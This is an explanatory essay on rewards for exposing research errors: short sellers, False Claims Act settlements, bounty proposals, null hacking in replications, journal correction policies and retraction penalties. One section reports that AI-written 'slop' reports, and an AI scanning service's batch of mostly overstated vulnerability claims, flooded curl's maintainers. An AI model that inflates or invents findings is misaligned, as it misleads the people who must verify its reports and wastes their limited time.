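In Science Integrity Digest's *Cassava Sciences* (2021), Elisabeth Bik, a specialist in scientific images, agreed with many of the petition's concerns and reported further problems. By July 2022, journals had retracted seven of the papers that Schrag questioned and attached warnings to three more. Schrag says he never bet against Cassava himself. He was hired as a checker by clients who stood to gain if the shares fell.

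Official investigations did not settle the matter. The FDA refused to halt the trials and said that a petition was the wrong way to intervene. CUNY said in a leaked report that Wang had not supported the disputed research with original images, according to Fierce Biotech's *Cassava implies 'short-sellers' to blame for leaking CUNY report alleging scientific misconduct*. Wang argued that the university's definition of original data was too strict. A federal grand jury indicted him in June 2024, but in October 2025 a court permanently dismissed the case at the Justice Department's request, according to Compliance Week's *DOJ dismisses indictment against Cassava advisor amid legal flaws*. His lawyers at Dykema (2025) call this a complete vindication.

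Cassava said in February 2026 that the Justice Department had also closed its investigation of the company, according to Reuters' *Cassava Sciences says US DOJ has closed investigation into company* (2026). By then Cassava had stopped developing simufilam for Alzheimer's after disappointing trial results. Neither outcome settles whether the images were sound, because prosecutors can drop a case for legal reasons and a drug can fail even when the research behind it is honest.

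A bounty pays only after a neutral arbiter has confirmed an error, but a short seller can profit as soon as other investors believe an accusation, even if it later proves false. Elizabeth McNally points out in *Conflicting interests* (2022), an editorial in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, that Cassava's share price plunged after the petition, although the FDA never acted on it. By some estimates, short sellers have made more than $100 million from the company's stock.

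McNally also describes people who emailed several journals at once, listing 25 suspect articles and demanding an investigation within 24 hours. The senders did not disclose whether they had a financial interest. Her journal now asks critics to declare such interests, as authors and referees already do. It also limits what it tells critics about its investigations, because they could trade on advance knowledge. McNally had an interest of her own, since her journal had published one of the disputed papers.

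Disclosure is a reasonable demand because it warns editors that a critic may have left out evidence in the authors' favour. But McNally also says that the journal will weigh financial conflicts when it decides how to follow up an allegation. The critic's motives are irrelevant when an image appears twice under different labels, because an editor can compare the two copies.

### A share of the recovered grants

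The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on behalf of the US government over false claims for federal money and keep part of what the government recovers. The largest known research case ended in March 2019, when Duke University agreed to pay $112.5 million. The government alleged that a technician had falsified or fabricated results from research on mice, and that Duke had used them in 30 grants between 2006 and 2018. Joseph Thomas, the former Duke employee who brought the lawsuit, received $33.75 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Duke University Agrees to Pay U.S. $112.5 Million to Settle False Claims*.

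Bricker Graydon's *Duke University to pay $112 million in research fraud settlement* explains that Thomas sued in 2014 and continued after the government declined to take over the case. He received his 30% share after five years of litigation that he could have lost. Duke risked losing more, up to $600 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Duke to pay $113 million in record research fraud case*.

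In December 2025 the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston agreed to pay $15 million in a similar case. The biologist Sholto David, who brought the case, will receive $2.625 million, or 17.5% of the settlement. Dana-Farber admitted that its researchers had used six federal grants for work that led to 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images and data. It also admitted that another researcher had won four grants with applications that cited an article without disclosing similar problems in it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*, the settlement involved no finding of legal liability. Duke's settlement also involved no such finding.

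Thomas had worked at Duke, but David was an outsider who had studied published images. He posted his concerns online about three months before he sued, according to Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025). The Wall Street Journal's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute to Pay $15 Million to Settle Fraud Allegations* reports that Dana-Farber then sought to retract six studies and correct 31 others. So David had done much of the checking, and made it public, before he sought a reward. The case does not show whether the prospect of money led him to look, since he may have planned to sue from the start. A reward of $2.6 million could still encourage other people to search published papers for duplicated images.

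These rewards cover only a small part of what can go wrong in research. The False Claims Act applies to false claims made knowingly or recklessly, so a whistleblower would earn nothing for reporting an honest mistake like Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet error, even if it influenced many budgets. The reward also depends on how much money the government recovers, not on how badly the error misled other scientists. At David's percentage, a recovery of $200,000 would bring the whistleblower $35,000, perhaps after years in court. Short sellers need a listed company whose value depends on the disputed finding, and hardly any papers in psychology, education or ecology affect a company in that way.

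Both kinds of reward also favour faults that are easy to demonstrate. An outsider can spot a duplicated blot in a published paper and show it to a judge or an investor in seconds. It is much harder to make money by exposing a poorly chosen comparison group or a variable that measures the wrong thing, even if such faults are more common. Neither system pays anyone to establish that a paper is sound.

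### A proposal for federal bounties

In *Bounty Hunters for Science*, a 2025 memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, Chris Said proposes that the US government pay for reports of serious problems in research it funds. The Office of Research Integrity, which reviews misconduct cases in federally funded health research, would run the programme. Its budget is about $15 million a year, and Said would add at least $1 million for bounties and one full-time employee. He models the proposal on the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting fines.

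Said wants the largest bounties to go to people who take the greatest risks, such as doctoral students who report their own supervisors. These students can lose a recommendation letter or even their degree, but they see raw data and laboratory practices that no outsider can. Bounties could also cover cases too small for a lawsuit. However, the proposed budget would pay for few of them. If the employee cost $150,000, the remaining $850,000 would fund 17 bounties of $50,000, each less than a year of the postdoctoral salary Wessel mentioned. David's reward alone was more than two and a half times the proposed minimum increase.

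Said's two main examples are less clear than he suggests. He treats Wang's case as proven fraud, but prosecutors dropped the charges three months after the memo appeared. He also writes that short sellers helped expose suspect images in an influential 2006 Alzheimer's paper by Sylvain Lesné and colleagues, but their help was indirect. According to Piller, Schrag came across Lesné's work while looking for examples to sharpen his analysis of the Cassava papers, and nobody paid him for what he found there.

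The memo also leaves open how the office would decide that a report deserves a bounty. In the Wang case, whoever reported the seven retracted papers could have collected if a retraction were enough, but the office would have paid nothing if it required a criminal conviction. It could instead wait for its own ruling, though Piller notes that misconduct reviews can take years and remain confidential unless they find misconduct. A student who has fallen out with a supervisor may need the money and public support much sooner.

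Said anticipates the objection that science works best when people care about truth rather than money. He replies that scientists already respond to incentives that do not always favour the truth. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks research is now free of such pressures, but it does not settle whether a bounty would find errors that would otherwise go unreported, or how many false accusations it would prompt.

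### Would the Gujarat reform work in research?

Misconduct investigations can have a conflict of interest much like the one in Gujarat. The Office of Research Integrity can tell a university to investigate its own scientist, and the university may then have to choose between its reputation and an honest report. Cassava hired investigators to review its own work and asked CUNY to look into Wang's. In 2022, while CUNY was still investigating, Cassava's chief executive announced that there was no evidence of misconduct. A funder could instead pay investigators from a central pool and assign them at random from a list of qualified people without ties to the university.

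The parallel with peer review is weaker, because editors, not authors, choose the referees, and a referee gains little by pleasing an author who may not know their name. The main problem in peer review is lack of effort, so backchecks are more relevant than random assignment.

Backchecks worked well in Gujarat partly because violations were so common. About 44% of readings at control factories were really over the limit. If the colleges repeated a fifth of the readings, an auditor who always wrote "within the limit" would have had about a 9% chance of being contradicted on each one. Suppose a journal backchecks a fifth of its referees' reports, one paper in ten contains an error, and the second checker finds 60% of errors. A referee who approves everything would have only a 1.2% chance of being caught on each paper, or 6% if the journal backchecked every report. Planted errors would work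 better, because the journal controls how common they are.

A backcheck also requires two competent people to agree on the answer, as they should about how much soot is in a chimney or whether a published table matches the data file. They may honestly disagree about a choice like Reinhart and Rogoff's weighting by country. If referees' pay depended on agreeing with a second checker, they would have a reason to write what a typical colleague would write and leave out unusual objections, even correct ones.

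The Gujarat regulator also had powers that journals lack. It could close a factory or cut off its electricity, and this threat probably explains why the dirtiest factories cleaned up once the reports became accurate. Even so, about 30% of factories in the trial submitted no audit in a given year. A journal has little leverage over authors once it has published their paper, but a funder could make access to data a condition of its grants.

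The evidence from Gujarat therefore applies most directly to checks with a definite answer, such as whether a laboratory's original images match the ones it published. The trial covered only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and backcheckers might eventually collude. In research, a central pool would stop a university from controlling who investigates its scientists, but investigators would still need records to check, and a laboratory may not have kept its original images.

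## What goes wrong when only failures are rewarded?

A checker who gains only from failures can try several analyses and report the one in which the effect disappears, just as a researcher who can publish only positive results can try several and report the one in which it appears.

A checker who wants a replication to fail may even have an easier task than a researcher who wants a positive result. If a replication is large enough to detect a real effect 80% of the time, a checker who could run five independent analyses would have a 67% chance of missing the effect at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). A researcher testing a treatment that does nothing has a 5% chance of a false positive on each try at the usual threshold, and a 23% chance of at least one in five tries (1 − 0.95⁵). The 67% and 23% figures are too high in practice, because analyses of the same data are not independent. Carelessness also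 helps the checker, since a small sample or a noisy measurement makes a real effect harder to detect.

A bounty offers some protection against false claims of error, because the checker is paid only after someone else confirms the error. Replicators usually get a publication instead, and a journal can publish a failure to replicate without establishing that the original was wrong.

### The voters who may have been there all along

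*Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien, 2019) calls the motivated pursuit of such failures "null hacking". Its example is a dispute over Christopher Bryan's own work. In 2011 he and others reported two experiments in which people took online surveys just before American elections. Those who answered questions about "being a voter" then voted at a significantly higher rate than those asked about "voting". Bryan proposed that the noun offers people an identity they value.

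The political scientist Alan Gerber and his colleagues repeated the test with more than 14 times as many people and found no effect. In 2016 they suggested that the original result might have been a false positive. Bryan objected that the original surveys came before a presidential election and a governor's race, whereas Gerber's came before party primaries in August. Nearly half of those primaries were uncontested, and fewer than 10% were competitive enough to attract much attention. Gerber's group replied that this difference was unlikely to explain the result.

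They nevertheless ran a second test before higher-profile elections for governor and mayor, and again reported no effect. Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the data and raised two objections. The first was that the survey ran from three days before the election until the polls closed and did not screen out people who had already voted, whose turnout the wording could not affect.

The second objection was to the statistical model. It controlled for gender, race, voting in 15 previous elections and other variables, and let their effects differ between states. That made 120 control variables, 25 of which the software dropped as redundant. Controlling for past voting can make an estimate more precise, but many of these variables were correlated, which made the result depend heavily on a few people. By a common guideline, 232 of the 3,078 participants had too much influence on the result.

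When Bryan and colleagues analyzed only people surveyed the day before the election, with no control variables, the noun wording raised turnout by 5.8 percentage points (p = 0.036). To show that they had not picked a convenient model themselves, they ran every model they considered reasonable, then added models with the replicators' choices. They also repeated the analysis on 10,000 copies of the data with the wording labels shuffled, so that any effect in the copies came from chance.

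| Models | Number | Share significant | Median rise in turnout | Shuffled copies with at least as many significant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those Bryan and colleagues considered reasonable | 270 | 51% | 3.6 points | 3.1% |
| The same, plus the replicators' choices | 1,200 | 42% | 2.9 points | 3.4% |
| Second row, but only people surveyed one or two days before | 218 | 99% | 4.2 points | 1.0% |

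In the last row, the only two models without a significant effect were the two that used the replicators' exact set of controls.

The published failure therefore depended on an unusual model, but it is less certain that the effect is real. Bryan and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. They argue that the original study's clear prediction justifies this, but a two-sided test would double the p-value of their simplest result to 0.072. They also chose the days in the last row after an analysis of the same data had shown little effect three days before the election. The original experiments had never surveyed anyone two days before the election. Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that they are not impartial.

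The dispute also doesn't show that the replicators wanted the replication to fail. Gerber's group ran a second study that answered their critics' main objection, and they posted the data that those critics used to challenge the result. They would have been unlikely to do either if they had been determined to discredit the original finding.

The design of a study can hide an effect before anyone chooses a statistical model. Bryan and colleagues describe an experiment that compared messages in letters asking for donations to a Korean charity, in which 11.8% of recipients donated. In a failed replication that used a mass email, fewer than 0.002% of recipients donated. With so few donors, no message could have done noticeably better than another.

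Authors can always find some difference between their study and a replication, and readers may give the original too much credit because it came first. Gelman suggests imagining that the large, preregistered replication came first and the smaller, uncontrolled study second. This helps only partly in the voting dispute, because the larger study also took place before much duller elections.

### Are overturned findings easier to publish?

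Bryan and colleagues say that replicators need to contradict a famous finding to get into a top journal and attract their colleagues' attention. Berinsky, Druckman and Yamamoto (2020), in *Publication Biases in Replication Studies*, tested for this preference for contradictory replications, which they call a "gotcha bias". They modeled how an original study and its replication reach publication, and used a vignette experiment to estimate the size of each bias in the model. In the experiment, political science professors at American universities that grant doctorates responded to short descriptions of studies that differed in chosen details.

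The professors favoured replications that contradicted the original, but they also favoured statistically significant results over non-significant ones, and original studies over replications. Berinsky and colleagues found that the two biases specific to replications were notably smaller than the general preference for significant results. A replication that overturns a positive finding usually has a non-significant result, so a replicator who finds no effect may lose more from the lack of significance than they gain from contradicting the original.

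This is weaker evidence of null hacking than Bryan and colleagues' argument would suggest. But professors judging invented studies may behave differently from editors choosing real ones, and psychology may differ from political science. Berinsky and colleagues also estimate that all the biases together increase false positives in the literature, so the preference for contradiction does not cancel the older preference for positive results.

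*Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology* describes how replicators in psychology once had to explain why their results differed from the original. That expectation weakened after Daryl Bem published experiments that seemed to show people predicting the future. Hardly anyone thought a failure to reproduce those results needed explaining, and psychologists increasingly accepted that other findings might also have been flukes. Failed replications became easier to publish. This was fair to replicators who had found real mistakes, but it also helped those who had run a poor study.

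### The curl bounty

Replicators are few and each study takes months, but a software bounty can attract hundreds of reports from strangers, so false alarms there cause a different kind of trouble. A small team led by the programmer Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used free program for transferring data over the internet. In April 2019 the project began offering bounties for security flaws through HackerOne, a platform that handles reports of such flaws.

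In his blog post *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026, daniel.haxx.se), Stenberg credits the programme with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for just over $100,000, or roughly $1,150 each. For years, more than 15% of reports were valid. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, so the team had to read more than 20 reports on average to find one real vulnerability.

Stenberg blames three changes. People sent in a flood of worthless reports written with AI, which he calls "AI slop". Reports that were not obviously AI-written also got worse, perhaps because AI had misled their authors too. And more reporters seemed determined to present whatever they found as a critical flaw, with little interest in helping to fix it. But by January 2026 Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

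The curl project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026 and promised to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who sent in slop. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

Money alone cannot explain the flood of reports to curl. Stenberg found that report volume had stayed flat or fallen slightly at other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. He does not know why curl fared worse.

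The months after the bounty ended are also hard to interpret. In *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, Stenberg wrote that fewer reports were arriving, though some were still slop. But he had also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, so either change could have caused the drop. He moved it back to HackerOne in March. The number of reports then rose sharply, and the share confirmed recovered to about 15 or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of his posts. When asked what he had done differently, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

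Willison (2026) relays in *The pressure* that by May the curl team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate and double the 2025 rate. The quality of reports had improved, but the number of false alarms had not fallen. If curl received 100 reports in 2024, these ratios imply about 225 over a similar period in 2025 and 450 in 2026. At the confirmation rates Stenberg gives, about 85 of the 2024 reports would have been false alarms, compared with 214 in 2025 and 380 in 2026. The number of real vulnerabilities would have fallen from about 15 to 11 and then risen to 68.

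Many of the other reports were still useful. In autumn 2026 Stenberg wrote that slop had practically disappeared since the spring, and that about 43% of the year's reports described ordinary bugs with no effect on security. His posts from that autumn mention no new payments, yet hundreds of reports had arrived within a few months, all prepared with some help from AI. The maintainers were so overloaded that from 26 October they asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone could help assess them.

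Exaggeration also continued without a bounty. Curl had asked to join a free scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic, and in November the service sent it 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described. But two months earlier, the same service had found one of curl's most serious flaws in years, so ignoring its reports would have been risky.

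### Who judges a report, and on what evidence?

An arbiter can stop invented errors from earning a bounty, but someone still has to read the reports. Google has its own security engineers do this, and Wang and colleagues note that most reports to its programmes do not reveal a bug in any product. A large company can pay for that work, but curl relies heavily on volunteers. In the Red Team Challenge, one arbiter sorted through 107 reports and accepted 18 issues.

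In *The case for a bug bounty in ML*, Rege proposes paying people to find errors in machine-learning papers. A different panel of three senior researchers would judge each claim, so that no one group dominated. He estimates that 100 papers would cost $3 million to $5 million, or $30,000 to $50,000 each, including bounties, computing and the panels. ERROR's whole budget is about 2,500 francs a paper. Rege thinks judging the claims and protecting the people involved would be much harder than designing the bounty.

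An overloaded arbiter also has a reason to accept fewer claims. Curl's maintainers now reject more minor vulnerabilities than they used to, partly because each one creates work for them and for everyone who uses the software. This may be sensible, but it makes the acceptance rate of five claims out of 45 look worse than it would have under the old standard. Outsiders can appeal the maintainers' decisions to the international programme that lists known vulnerabilities. *Scrutinize our assessments* also invites anyone with a convincing argument to challenge a decision.

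Another way to save the arbiter's time is to require a demonstration. Stenberg asks reporters to supply a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, because otherwise the maintainers have to write one. Someone who reports a coding error in a paper could send a corrected script that changes the published number. Herndon could have met that requirement easily once he had the spreadsheet.

But an error can be demonstrated and still not matter. Anthropic's 45 reports came with reproducers, yet most concerned trivial problems that no user had run into. AI tools can now write a reproducer in a prompt or two, so requiring one screens out fewer people than it used to. The requirement would also exclude a statistician who thinks a trial used the wrong comparison group, because no script can settle whether she is right.

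### Agreeing on the test first

A checker who writes down the analysis before seeing the data cannot try five analyses and report the one least favorable to the original finding. Some journals go further with Registered Reports, in which they review the plan and agree to publish the study whatever the result. This also removes most of the reward for a failed replication, since a successful one would be published too.

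Bryan and colleagues warn that a fixed plan does not prevent null hacking. A replicator can register an unnecessarily strict test, or a model with dozens of overlapping controls, and then get a misleading failure while following the plan. Running many models, as Bryan and colleagues did, makes such a choice visible, but someone still has to decide which models are reasonable. A fixed plan also makes it harder to respond to surprises. Registered Reports stop reviewers from attacking a study merely because they dislike its result, but also from using the result to object to its design, even if the study tested emails that hardly anyone opened.

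The original author is well placed to notice such problems. Rege proposes giving authors a set period to respond, then publishing their reply as prominently as the criticism, along with any unresolved disputes. A reply can improve the evidence. In the voting dispute, criticism of the first replication led to a better second one. But that replication appeared about two years after the first exchange, and in the meantime an article in *The Atlantic* had presented the failure as evidence that psychology's simple tricks were not holding up. Authors can also use a right of reply to stall, especially if only they understand the data.

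The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. Bryan and Gerber could have agreed on which elections to use, which days to survey, which variables to control for and whether to record the time of each interview. The original experiments stopped at nine in the morning on election day, but the second replication did not record interview times, so nobody could later pick out the people surveyed before nine.

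In an adversarial collaboration, opponents have to trust each other enough to work together for months, and each risks public defeat. They may also settle on a test so narrow that the loser can dismiss the result. The method suits an important finding disputed by two committed camps, but most papers do not have even one person eager to check them.

Another way to remove the checker's stake in the result is to hire someone with no view on it. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* describes a project that paid independent laboratories to repeat well-known experiments. A sceptic can still object that the original researchers had skills the contractors lacked. An adversarial collaboration would avoid that objection.

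### Charging for false claims

A journal could instead make each checker pay a deposit, and keep it if the arbiter rejects the claim. In an earlier example, a bounty of 1,667 was just enough to make careful checking pay when 40% of papers contained an error. If the arbiter mistakenly accepts one false claim in ten, an invented error earns 167 on average. The checker loses the deposit, D, in the other nine cases, so the claim stops being profitable when:

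0.9 × D > 0.1 × 1,667

The deposit must therefore exceed about 185. This assumes that inventing an error takes no time, which AI has made nearly true.

An honest checker also loses money when the arbiter makes mistakes. If the arbiter wrongly rejects one correct report in five, a correct report earns 1,333 on average without a deposit (80% of the bounty). A deposit of 185, forfeited when a report is rejected, lowers that average by 37 to 1,296. The table shows how this cost rises when the arbiter is worse at spotting false claims.

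| False claims accepted | Average gain from a false claim | Smallest deposit that deters it | Average cost to an honest checker per correct report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 17 | 3 |
| 10% | 167 | 185 | 37 |
| 30% | 500 | 714 | 143 |

Even a small cost matters here, because the original bounty only just covered the work. A careful check costs 400 and has a 24% chance of finding an error. With wrongful rejections and the deposit, it now earns only 311 on average. To make checking worthwhile again, the journal would have to raise the bounty to about 2,143 and the deposit to 238. Only about 60 of the increase in the bounty makes up for the deposit, and the rest makes up for wrongful rejections, so the journal would gain more from a more accurate arbiter than from abolishing the deposit.

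A deposit of 185 also does little about sincere but sloppy reports, because it discourages only claims with less than a 10% chance of success. A reporter who succeeded 15% of the time, the average in curl's better years, would make about 93 per report. At curl's 2025 rate of 5%, they would lose about 92. If the journal wanted only claims that were more likely right than wrong, the deposit would have to be as large as the bounty, and few students could afford to risk 1,667.

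Stenberg considered charging a small fee for each report but decided against it. He expected trouble with international payments and refunds, and thought a fee would put off some people who had found real flaws. A refundable deposit would be fairer to them but would involve even more payments. Forfeited deposits should go to someone other than the arbiter, who would otherwise profit from rejecting claims. Banning bad reporters is easier, but many of curl's reporters use pseudonyms, so a banned one may be able to return under another name.

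### Paying for the right verdict

A journal can avoid requiring deposits by also paying checkers who correctly report that a paper is sound. A checker who invents an error in a sound paper then gives up that payment. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat worked on a similar principle.

Suppose the journal pays 250 for a correct clean report, on top of the 1,667 bounty for finding an error. Even a careful checker misses some errors, so when she finds nothing she can be only about 79% sure that the paper is sound. She can then expect about 197 from a clean report, more than the 167 she could expect from inventing an error. Paying only for correct clean reports, rather than for all of them, also preserves her reason to look, because a careless checker who passes a faulty paper gets nothing.

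Paying 250 for each correct clean report costs the journal an average of 150 per paper, since 60% of the papers are sound. The greater difficulty is finding out which papers are sound. The journal knows where it planted errors, but confirming that a paper has none takes another careful check, which costs a further 400 and would miss 40% of errors. Some careless clean reports would still earn the 250. In a dispute like the one over "being a voter", the journal would also have to decide who was right before paying anyone for accuracy.

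## What gets a found error published and corrected?

After an arbiter confirms an error and pays the checker who found it, the paper still looks the same to its readers. Only the journal can attach a correction or retract the paper. Most checkers start by emailing the authors. If that fails, they can send the journal a letter or comment, which it may publish with the authors' reply. If they suspect fabrication, they can also ask the authors' employer to investigate. At each stage, the checker depends on people who gain little by acting quickly.

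### Writing to the journal

In the summer of 2014 David Allison, an obesity researcher, read a paper on how a change in fast-food consumption would affect children's weight. Its mathematical model overestimated effects more than tenfold. He and others explained the problem in a letter to the journal, and months later they learned that the authors had decided to retract the paper. *A tragedy of errors* (2016), by Allison, Brown and colleagues, reports that they tried to get more than 25 serious errors in other papers corrected and identified at least a dozen more, then gave up because the work took too much of their time.

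In one case, Allison's group reanalysed data that a paper's authors had posted online and wrote to the journal within two weeks. The journal took 11 months to accept the letter and decide on a retraction, and had published neither when the group wrote its article. In another case, a statistical review commissioned by the journal confirmed the error, but the authors refused to retract the paper. The journal posted the authors' response alongside a summary of its reviewers' criticisms.

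Courtesy could also delay corrections. A third paper's authors offered to reanalyse their data and then went quiet for a month, so the group sent the journal a letter, which it accepted within three weeks. The authors then promised a reply, and the group asked the journal to hold the letter back so that both sides could work together. Ten months after the group found the error, nothing about it had been published.

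Some journals also charged for letters criticising papers. One asked for $1,716, after a discount, to consider a letter, and another from the same publisher asked for about $2,100 to publish one. One publisher said it would charge authors $10,000 if they asked to withdraw their own paper, which would penalise those who admitted an error.

Allison and colleagues had picked papers that caught their eye in their own field, so we can't infer from their experience how often journals behave like this. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, read the policies of 330 leading journals, 15 in each of 22 fields. They found that 123 (37%) had no way to submit a criticism of a published paper. Of these, 83 belonged to the Committee on Publication Ethics, which tells journals in its guidelines to allow such debate.

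Among the other journals that stated numerical limits, the median length limit was 1,000 words and the median deadline was 12 weeks from publication. Many set no deadline, but leading medical journals were especially strict. The table gives some of the limits that Hardwicke and colleagues found on journal websites in late 2019 and early 2020.

| Journal | Type of criticism | Maximum length | Time limit after publication |
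|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | Letter | 175 words | 3 weeks |
| *The Lancet* | Letter | 250 words | 2 weeks |
| *JAMA* | Letter | 400 words | 4 weeks |
| *Science* | Letter | 300 words | 3 months |
| *Science* | Technical comment | 1,000 words | 3 months |

Herndon received the debt paper's spreadsheet about three years after publication, so he would have missed all of these deadlines. Strict limits make it harder to publish reproductions, which take longer and need more explanation than criticisms based on the text alone. Some journals make exceptions. *Neurology* gave letter writers eight weeks but waived the limit for possible errors in data or analysis. A few also accept online comments under looser rules, but readers can easily overlook the comments.

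Hardwicke and colleagues then took a random sample of 2,066 articles from 2018, all from journals that accept criticism. Only 39 of the articles (1.9%) had a linked published critique. Two of the 58 critiques led to a correction. Authors replied to 44 critiques, and said in 41 of those replies that their conclusions had not changed.

Many of the critiques behind these figures may not have called for a correction, so the figures may exaggerate how little criticism affects authors. Most critiques questioned the interpretation, and 51 of the 58 contained no new data or analysis. Hardwicke and colleagues left retracted articles out of the sample, so they could not have counted any critiques that led to a retraction. They also had no record of letters that journals rejected, so we don't know what share of valid error reports editors turn away.

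Sometimes a journal fails to publish a correction it has agreed to. In 2016 Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist who later became president of Stanford University, agreed with editors at *Science* on the wording of corrections to his papers, but the journal never posted them. Its spokesperson told STAT that the journal took full responsibility but could not find out what had gone wrong, because it kept emails for only five years (*Mistakes Happen in Research But Corrections Often Don't*, 2023).

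### Who gets the credit?

A critic can go unrewarded even when the paper they criticized is retracted. In March 2024 *Nature* published a study of how sexual selection may shape the songs of male zebra finches. The study relied partly on pairs of synthetic songs. That August the ornithologist Martin Bulla and two colleagues sent *Nature* a formal comment objecting to the study's design and statistics. They calculated that one song pair was reliable only 59% of the time and another only 79%.

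*Nature* rejected the comment after two rounds of peer review. The referees saw merit in some of the points and had reservations about others. In April 2026, about 20 months after Bulla's group submitted the comment, the authors retracted the paper because the reliability of the same two song pairs was 35% and 75% in their own new analysis.

Bulla asked *Nature* to name his group in the retraction notice. Henry Gee, a senior editor, refused. He said that changing the notice was no longer practical because it would require a new draft, another internal review, the authors' agreement and advice from referees. He also told Bulla that the retraction was about "something else entirely". But Todd Roberts, the paper's corresponding author, told Retraction Watch that the critics had "prompted us to check the synthetic song pairs" (*Critics of birdsong study fight to be named in Nature’s retraction*,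 2026).

The referees' doubts may have justified rejecting the comment, but they have little bearing on who prompted the check. The notice could have included a sentence crediting the critics with prompting it, without endorsing the rest of their argument. Two researchers at Vanderbilt University might also deserve credit, since they had warned about part of the method in a commentary that *Nature* published alongside the original paper.

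Many journals now thank critics in their notices, and some publishers let critics choose whether to be named, because many prefer to stay anonymous. Other publishers still refuse to name them. Allison co-wrote *Data sleuths’ work is thankless. They must get credit for retractions* in Times Higher Education after Springer Nature declined to name his team in a retraction notice they had prompted. Naming critics costs the publisher almost nothing, and a doctoral student could list the credit in a job application.

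### Gino v. Harvard

In *Our (First?) Day In Court* (2024), the three behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada recount finding evidence of fabricated data in four studies co-authored by Francesca Gino, a Harvard Business School professor known for her research on dishonesty. They took their allegations to Harvard in 2021, before publishing them. Harvard investigated, placed Gino on leave for two years, told her to request retractions and took away her endowed chair.

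Gino denies any misconduct. In August 2023 she sued Harvard and the three bloggers for at least $25 million, as Shin (2023) reported in Fortune. In September 2024, after the bloggers had been defendants for more than a year, Judge Myong Joun dismissed her defamation claims, and she removed the bloggers from the next version of her complaint, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Francesca Gino Amends Lawsuit Against Harvard*. Joun later refused to make her pay the bloggers' legal bills. He thought her claims weak, but the bloggers had not shown that she had sued in bad faith, according to Poets&Quants' *Francesca Gino Wins a Round in Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (2025).

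Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. On 2 November 2026, Joun ruled for the university on all eight of her remaining claims against it, which cancelled a trial set for December. He did not decide whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Later that month Gino asked him to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract, and he has not yet entered a final judgment (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). Harvard is countersuing her for defamation, alleging that she gave it a falsified dataset in her defence, and has asked the court to penalise her for allegedly destroying evidence.

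University investigations can have time limits too. Harvard's policy generally covers only the past six years, and three of the four papers were older than that when Harvard received the allegations. Harvard investigated those papers anyway because Gino had cited them more recently. She disputes that decision and the evidence on the fourth paper.

One lawsuit isn't enough to show how often critics are sued, and a checker who reports a coding slip runs much less risk than one who reports apparent fabrication. But there is often no reward available to the critics who could lose the most. Data Colada's authors were established professors who could ask a court to dismiss the claims. A postdoctoral researcher who read about the case might reasonably decide to say nothing, even if a programme like ERROR offered 2,500 francs.

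### What authors lose by owning up

Authors are often the first to discover that their papers are wrong, and they don't need anyone's permission to look at the data. The Loss-of-Confidence Project invited psychologists to explain in public why they no longer trusted one of their published findings, and 13 did so. Julia Rohrer and colleagues reported on the project in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021) and also surveyed about 300 researchers from various fields. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings, but fewer than a fifth of those cases were public. The respondents had volunteered, so the figures may not hold for scientists in general.

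Some of the researchers who stayed silent were unsure that the problem was serious enough, or did not want to upset their co-authors. Others worried about how people would react. *How likely are academics to confess to errors in research?* (Else, 2017) reports that Richard Mann, a junior postdoctoral researcher, felt as if the "ground opened up" beneath him when he learned that the most important paper of his short career was flawed. He was about to give a seminar on it.

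Economists have measured part of the penalty by checking whether scientists' earlier papers are cited less after a retraction than those of similar scientists without one. A drop suggests that colleagues have lost trust in the person as well as the retracted work. *The Retraction Penalty* (2013), by Lu, Jin and colleagues, put the average loss at 6.9% a year for each earlier paper, but the loss disappeared when authors had reported the error themselves.

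*The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) found that after scientists had a paper retracted, citations to their earlier work fell by 10% on average. The drop reached 20% in clear cases of misconduct, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. Eminent scientists lost more than others after fraud or misconduct, but the study found no evidence of such a difference after honest mistakes. Honest mistakes may still reduce citations, but the loss seemed similar for famous and obscure scientists.

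We also cannot conclude that confessing to an error protects an author. People who report their own errors have usually made honest mistakes, while more of those exposed by others have cheated. Colleagues may be responding to that difference rather than to the confession. Citations also don't measure other kinds of harm, such as a young researcher missing out on a job.

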